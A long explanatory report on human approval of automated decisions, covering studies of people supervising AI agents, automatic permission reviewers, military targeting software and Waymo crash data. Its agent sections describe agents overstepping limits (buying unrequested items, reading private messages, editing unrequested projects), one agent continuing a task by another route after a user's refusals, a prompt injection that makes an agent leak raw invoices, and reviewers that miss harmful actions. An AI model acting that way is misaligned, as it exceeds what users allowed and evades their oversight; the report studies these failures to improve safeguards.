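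The number of decisions also matters. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes the effect of targeting software on people's judgement from its effect on how many lawful targets an armed force can find and attack. Experiments measure only the effect on judgement. If software raises the number of proposed strikes from ten a day to a hundred, and officers stay as careful as before, they will still mistakenly approve ten times as many strikes.

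Errors of omission are the hardest to study. The aircraft experiments could not measure them, because participants could correct an answer only after advice had appeared. Skitka could measure them only because the gauges and the map stayed on the screen, where participants could check them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software decides which options reach a commander. The commander never sees the other options, which is a different problem from giving too much weight to a visible one. To test for this, an experimenter would have to hide the real launcher among the vehicles the software had discarded and see whether anyone asked to look at them.

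## Studies of people approving agents' actions

A cadet judges one aircraft at a time as friendly or not, but someone supervising a software agent answers a stream of requests. Most are harmless, and the supervisor has to notice the few actions that go beyond what they asked for, which researchers call overreach.

### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults who did not work in software supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. This took about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages.

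Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approving each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** For 44 people, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

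| Average per person | Approving each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests to answer | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but writing them took time, and the small overall saving could be due to chance. Under all three designs, the assistant completed most of the necessary actions. Participants also reported feeling in control under all three, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a design protects them.

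The standing rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a person. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones.

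No necessary action used private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked nothing necessary. But participants could not have known that when they wrote the rules, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

The automatic reviewer in this experiment never blocked anything by itself, so the result provides some evidence about referring doubtful cases to people but little about products in which a model can refuse an action. The reviewer picked out every overreach action, and seven of the ten requests it passed on were overreach. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but they still approved those seven requests 46% of the time.

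### Why the approval rates are exploratory

People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 46.1% under automatic review and 40.3% among those who approved each action. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because it was not preregistered. The groups also saw different requests, because people with standing rules answered only those for which they had chosen "ask", while everyone in the other two groups had to answer all seven. Anyone firmly opposed to the assistant reading their messages could write a "never" rule and so not be counted for that request. Of the 23 people with standing rules who saw it, 17 approved it, and the approval rate excludes the other 12 people in the group.

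This filtering cannot explain the whole gap. Even if everyone with a "never" rule had denied the request and everyone with an "allow" rule had approved it, the approval rate would have been 148 out of 245, or 60%, still well above the rates in the other two groups. People who had written rules may have felt they had already taken precautions, but the designs differed in too many ways to test that explanation.

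Assignment to the groups was also not entirely random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. In the original random sample, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approving each action, but only 16 people in that sample used them.

Overreach is also sometimes welcome. All 31 people with standing rules who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and they may have been glad of the call. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 61% for standing rules, 40% for automatic review and 32% for approving each action, so the pattern remains. People with standing rules received 56 requests for overreach actions after answering "never" to a matching example before the day began, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and nobody's real money or messages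 were at risk.

### What software practitioners say they do

People who use agents at work have more at stake and more practice using them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others about the main findings. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly half (48%) said they read requests carefully, while 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most pay more attention when the stakes are higher, and 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described letting the agent generate the code, testing that it ran and shipping it without reading it.

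Almost all the practitioners (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 59% would never let it see email and other personal information. Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because backups make many deletions reversible. A rule that lets an agent read freely and stops it only before it changes something would therefore allow access that most of these practitioners would never grant.

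One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one command and ruling out a whole approach. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not requested.

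The participants were volunteers, many reached through professional contacts and social media, who described their own behaviour. People tend to overstate how carefully they read, so the 48% is probably too high. The study is better evidence about why people stop reading than about how many do. The reasons include repetition, deadlines and growing familiarity.

### What the companies' own figures show

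Usage data avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the figure was 97% by August 2026, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

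That is a plausible account of how programmers work, but interrupting the office agent is too late once it has paid the wrong supplier. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). They were managing the quality of the work, and the figures do not measure how many would have noticed a dangerous action.

### Good requests or inattentive people

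A reviewer who approves 97% of requests can still be supervising excellently. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which stopped most overreach in tests, still approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of real internal work.

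A study needs separate approval rates for good and bad requests to show whether people are paying attention to what they approve. If they are paying no attention, the rates will be the same. The wider the gap between the rates, the more people's decisions depend on what the agent is asking to do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the final step looks harmless.

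Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

| Test | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving each action | 94% | 40% | 54 points |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | 92% | 55% | 37 points |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the combined effect | 86% | 24% | 62 points |
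| Anthropic's paid testers | Not reported | 86% | At most 14 points |

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the others, although their bad request was clearly dangerous. In the other two experiments, more than a third of the requests were bad, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers met one bad request among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop in refusals is good evidence of inattention, because a command is no safer for arriving late.

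The 13.6% may still be too low for people protecting their own work, because the testers used a test environment where a mistake would not have harmed them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests tire people out but wants more independent evidence that automatic review is safe, especially against prompt injection.

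The experiment by Hossain and colleagues also shows that people approve some harmful requests because the prompt omits the grounds for refusing, not because they are inattentive. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps to the prompt cut approvals of harmful requests from 55% to 32.5%. Stating the combined effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, cut them further to 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the basic one.

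*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often users prevented one by refusing approval.

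A company could get better data from ordinary use by showing consenting users harmless imitations of dangerous requests at random points in their work. If users refused often at first but less often as prompts accumulated, the problem would be fatigue. If they rarely refused even at first, but refused more often when the prompt explained the consequences, the problem would be missing information. Decision times would be less useful, because an expert can correctly approve a familiar command in a second.

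### How often automatic reviewers miss

Whether a model should replace the person approving an agent's actions depends on how often the model itself makes mistakes, and published miss rates range from under 1% to 81%.

| Harmful actions in the test | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach inside Anthropic | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% |
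| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | Claude Code | 11% |
| Overreach on deliberately ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 81% |
| Artificial overreach | OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections | OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.7% |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of an early version of Claude Code's auto mode. In the tasks, the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, as when someone asks for a clean-up without listing what may be deleted. More than a third of the agent's changes were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their tasks differ from normal traffic, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier,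 so the result is better evidence about ambiguous requests than about the failure rate in everyday use.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history. Automatic review is therefore weakest at judging what the user meant, which is where asking the user would help most.

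However, asking a tired user may add little. In the test with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the people who saw those same commands refused only six. Using a person as a second check after the classifier would therefore have caught about 5% of its misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference does not show that auto mode prevented the harm.

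### When a refusal can be the boundary

These studies give little support to a boundary that depends on a person rejecting one routine prompt among dozens, but they do not show that people will approve anything. Yan's participants denied most overreach when asked to approve each action, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another method, but the rejections do show that people engage with infrequent requests whose consequences they can see.

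An office agent should therefore interrupt its user rarely, perhaps only for payments above a set amount or to a new account. The request should show the payee, the amount and the invoice being paid. If the user already knows the answer, a fixed rule that blocks the action is safer than asking again, though it will sometimes stop useful work.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own testers caught few dangerous commands. The advice is sound if those reviews are rare and separate from routine prompts. For everything else in auto mode, a model decides which actions go ahead and which a person sees, so the line between the agent's work and the user's decisions depends on that model's judgement of what the user would have wanted.

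## The record from recent wars

In war, people approve strikes under pressures that no laboratory can reproduce. But outsiders rarely learn what those people saw, how long they had to decide, or how many bad recommendations they had already rejected. The best-documented case is from 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators published much of what had gone wrong.

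### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery follows objects on radar, and its software classifies them largely by how they move. An operator orders each launch in one mode, while in another the system fires by itself unless an operator stops it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace this capability to fire by itself to the expert systems of the 1980s.

On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, so the operators had about a minute to decide. The jet did not respond to electronic interrogation, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from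 the United States, so the operators had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world. The US Army had trained the operators to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

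On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had its launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing on its own. When a missile appeared to be coming towards them, a commander told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

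In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had worked poorly and that battery crews had too little information about nearby aircraft. The system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the Board wanted operators more involved. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, software that misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile would produce as many false missiles as real ones.

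The Patriot launchers were stationary, so the relevant line was between classifying an object and firing at it. In the Tornado case, people formally made the decision to fire, but they had only the system's classification, an unanswered identification signal and one minute to decide. In the F/A-18 case, the system itself fired. Standby was a good safeguard until a commander took the launchers off it to prepare them, which in automatic mode amounted to permission to fire. Engineers who rely on such a safeguard therefore need to consider what other reasons people might have for releasing it.

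### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that Israeli officers had spent very little time considering targets proposed by software. Such software does not fire weapons itself, which should leave people more time to think.

Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Even so, they said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm the target was a man. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home.

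At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so officers may have spent less time than that. The more serious problem is that they were checking whether the target was male, which would not catch a man who shared a militant's name or had bought a militant's old phone. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the names, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes.

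The Israeli army denied the central claims, stating that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Some of this disagreement is about words, since a database that combines many sources and ranks people could fit both descriptions. But whether analysts examined the evidence behind each name is a question of fact, and the army's description of its procedures does not show whether officers followed them.

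A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that, from the first day of the war, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that it had obeyed the law. This is good evidence that commanders loosened the limits on strikes, but it does not establish that 20 seconds was the normal review time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Lavender and the Gospel (the English name for Habsora) among the decision-support systems Israel has adopted. No technical inquiry comparable to those into the Patriot shootdowns appears to be public.

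If the officers' account is right, the choice of whom to bomb had in effect passed from officers to the software, though officers still authorised the bombings. The alerts also did more than locate a man, because an alert that sends the bomb to his home instead of his workplace determines whether his children are beside him when it lands.

The Israeli personnel in the experiments described earlier strongly distrusted an AI system's proposals, but an officer with a long list and superiors waiting for results may behave differently.

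### How fast Maven worked in the war with Iran

The US military attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and afterwards publicly linked Project Maven to particular strikes for the first time. Airwars, which records civilian harm, quotes Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

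Two years later, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the Maven Smart System did much more. It combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* takes this description from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who was speaking at a conference held by Palantir, the company that makes Maven.

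O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is about one every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every three minutes over the month.

Those intervals are not review times, because many people work at once and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. Calculating the time per review requires the number of reviewers, which is not public for this campaign. The best available staff numbers are from the Army corps that used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with 20. The table applies them to Iran only as an illustration. It assumes that each person works a 12-hour shift every day, only reviews targets, and handles each target alone.

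| Reviewers | Time per target on the first day | Time per target over the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 200 | 2.4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 55 hours |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target, each gets a third of the time available for it. With twenty people sharing the work, each review on the first day would have lasted less than five minutes, which is enough to read a summary but hardly enough to question where it came from.

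Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

The danger may have increased as the war went on. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Targets on such a list may have been studied for years. New targets found during the fighting have usually been studied less, but they avoid the main weakness of an old list, which is that its information may be outdated.

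### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts it at 165 or more.

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still labelled the building as part of the base.

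National Public Radio (NPR) was the first news organisation to report that precision weapons had apparently hit the school, and it raised the possibility that outdated US target lists showed the building as military (Michigan Public, 2026). On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) broke the news that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had reportedly created the coordinates from the old data, and people briefed on the inquiry could not yet explain who had failed to check the data. Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* carried a similar account from a person familiar with the findings.

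AI's role is harder to establish. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. People have given three answers.

Officials told The New York Times that the strike was "human error", regardless of how the target had been selected. They also said that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers, according to Futurism. Calling the strike "human error" assigns responsibility to people but leaves open whether software contributed to the mistake.

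*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI was not the cause. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the base would have been on a target list that analysts had built over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, AI would more likely have caught the mistake than made it.

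O'Connor, by contrast, cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Just Security suggests how the old label and overreliance on AI could both have contributed. If Maven took in the label without checking it, the software did not create the error but may have made the label look more reliable than it was.

The evidence for the outdated label is strong, because the inquiry's reported findings agree with satellite images that anyone can examine. Albergotti's account of how people normally review such targets is plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened to this one. No published evidence shows either that Maven proposed the school or that it had no influence on the reviewers. A record of what appeared on their screens would settle much of this. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

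By any of these accounts, the military kept navigation separate from the decision to strike. People approved the target, and the missiles flew themselves to the given coordinates. The navigation worked as intended. The failure came earlier, when the staff developed the target. Later reviewers apparently relied on the same label instead of checking an independent source, which an internet search would have provided with very little effort.

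In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) summarises the finding as an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. In *UN Report*, written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) stresses that the mission thought the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building. That is compatible with a mistake about what the building was. Just Security had argued months earlier that a mistake rooted in old data would probably fall short of the intent that the International Criminal Court requires, though officers might still be guilty of neglecting their duty under US military law. These commentators disagree about how badly people failed, but none of them treats the software as responsible for verifying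 the target.

The military responded by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and must refresh planned targets before a strike.

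These changes are sensible because they address the mistake that apparently killed the children. They also give software a larger part in verification. A reviewer who knows that Maven checks for schools may stop looking for them, much as Skitka's students stopped watching their gauges. Officials say that Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so a wrong label that it flags remains until a person changes it.

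### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, both armies use software that takes over parts of a drone's flight, mainly because jamming can cut off the drone's satellite navigation and radio link.

Navigation aids estimate the drone's position without satellites, for instance by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Terminal guidance covers the last part of an attack. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal fails. Because a person chose the target, this stays on the navigation side of the line unless the software loses the vehicle and fixes on another.

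Automatic target recognition goes further, because the software compares objects in view with the kinds it has learned to find. The software is advising when it shows a match to the pilot, but it is selecting the target if it attacks the match after the link has failed. Loss of signal may be the only difference between these cases, so jamming can switch the software from advising to selecting in the middle of a flight, when nobody is in a position to approve the change.

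There is no settled way to describe these weapons, even within a single CSIS paper. Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy computed on the drone itself, but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" means that a drone plans its route, navigates, finds a target and decides how to strike it, while "fully autonomous" means only that it attacks without a pilot. But Bondar and Mande do not draw that distinction, and they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous in the sentence right after they say nobody has fielded the complete capability. Quoting either statement alone would misrepresent how certain the evidence is.

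### The test near Bakhmut

Reports in 2026 described what may have been the first deaths caused by fully autonomous drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The article links to a New Scientist story and to June 2026 coverage by Ars Technica, which called the attack a one-time test.

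Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. He said that once the drones are launched at a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead".

If that is accurate, the test deliberately crossed the line by letting software choose whom to hit. People chose the field and the moment. Nearly all the human judgement therefore went into choosing the area, and that choice would have been defensible only if they had good reason to think that everyone in the field was an enemy soldier. Kokhanovskyy's remark implies that they were confident of this but doesn't explain why.

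The claim needs some caution because a drone maker has a commercial interest in convincing buyers that the technology works, and the public learned of the test long after it happened. The army also reportedly ran the test only once, so it is poor evidence of how Ukraine normally fights. It shows that such an attack was possible around 2024, but not how often the software would have picked the wrong person.

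### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that The New York Times published the first detailed account on 24 August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the findings to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

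Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to image recognition. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its software was unencrypted, so they could read the code that told the drone what to look for. The drone also lacked the parts needed for remote piloting, which is strong evidence that nobody was steering it. The code is weaker evidence about the choice of target, because it can show what the drone could recognise without showing what it picked out on that flight.

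Accounts differ on how much the operators decided. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the petrol station. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), they sent it to the area, where the AI reportedly selected the particular object. If the operators picked those specific tanks, the software only had to find them, but if they gave the drone a place and a kind of object, the software made the final selection, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

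Neither version explains the three deaths, which apparently resulted from a steering error. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, spraying the area with fragments. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it had failed to clear a building and that the victims were sheltering nearby. Headlines concentrated instead on a machine that chose its own target.

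Avoiding a wall is almost purely a navigation function. A designer who rated it as low-risk because a crash would destroy only the drone would have overlooked the warhead on board and the people below. A human pilot might also have hit the wall, so the case does not prove that the software flew worse. The people who sent an armed drone to fuel tanks in a city had already accepted a serious danger to civilians, whichever part of the system failed.

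### Why wartime reports are hard to weigh

Many publications reported the Zaporizhzhia strike, but most of them repeat one newspaper article. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and the reports by Meduza, CNN Brasil and The Insider all appeared within a day of that article. Because these four reports draw on the same investigators, their agreement adds little evidence. The details may well be correct, but the officials who described the wreckage were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russia.

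Officials and companies have interests too. An army may call its software a database when critics ask who chose the targets, and the supplier may call the same software decisive when it wants to sell more. Unnamed officers can reveal what official statements leave out, but outsiders can't check whether those officers' unit was typical.

Nobody has published how many of Maven's suggestions officers rejected, or how many errors those officers caught. Without those numbers, outsiders can't distinguish a campaign with one terrible mistake in 13,000 strikes from one with hundreds of such mistakes that nobody investigated. The Patriot inquiries are unusually useful partly because investigators counted the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

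There is also little to compare the machines with. People have made similar mistakes without them. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged the contradictions, but still wants people to decide whether to kill.

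Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who or what made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The software that speeds up targeting could also record what each reviewer saw, how long they looked and what they rejected. An inquiry into the next Minab would then have better evidence than the memories of the people involved.

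## The record from driving and aviation

A driver approaching a junction chooses a speed, a path and whether to give way, and a mistake in any of these can kill someone. Steering is therefore the dangerous part of driving, and there is no later decision, like whether to fire a weapon, to leave to a person. Letting a machine steer while reserving the strike for a person assumes that steering is harmless.

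A company that lets software navigate a car also lets it make consequential decisions. Driving and flying produce much better evidence than war does. Companies must report crashes, investigators publish second-by-second accounts of what the machine did, and researchers can compare the software with ordinary drivers on the same streets.

### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers:

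| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo weights the human figures toward the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, since federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a peer-reviewed study of the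 first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows don't use the correction, so Waymo's advantage does not depend on it.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest where giving way matters most. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would be expected to have 404 over the same distance. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

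The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected, and the company has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It therefore shows that the cars are safer than existing traffic, which is a lower standard than an alert driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this limitation, finding that over 25 million miles its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

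The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, very close to the company's own figure.

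The institute's researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of the cars' crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes qualified. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. There is strong evidence that Waymo's software handles city streets better than the average driver, but it covers only one company's cars on the streets where they have driven.

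### Cars in a closed freeway

The good results from the city-street comparison don't cover freeways, where Waymo had its most public failures of 2026. In May, San Francisco resident Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) quotes an account of the car going "through the cones" and then speeding up. Other Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

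In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that Waymo had paused its freeway service and recalled the cars for a software update after more than a dozen such incidents. The service later resumed, but in November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

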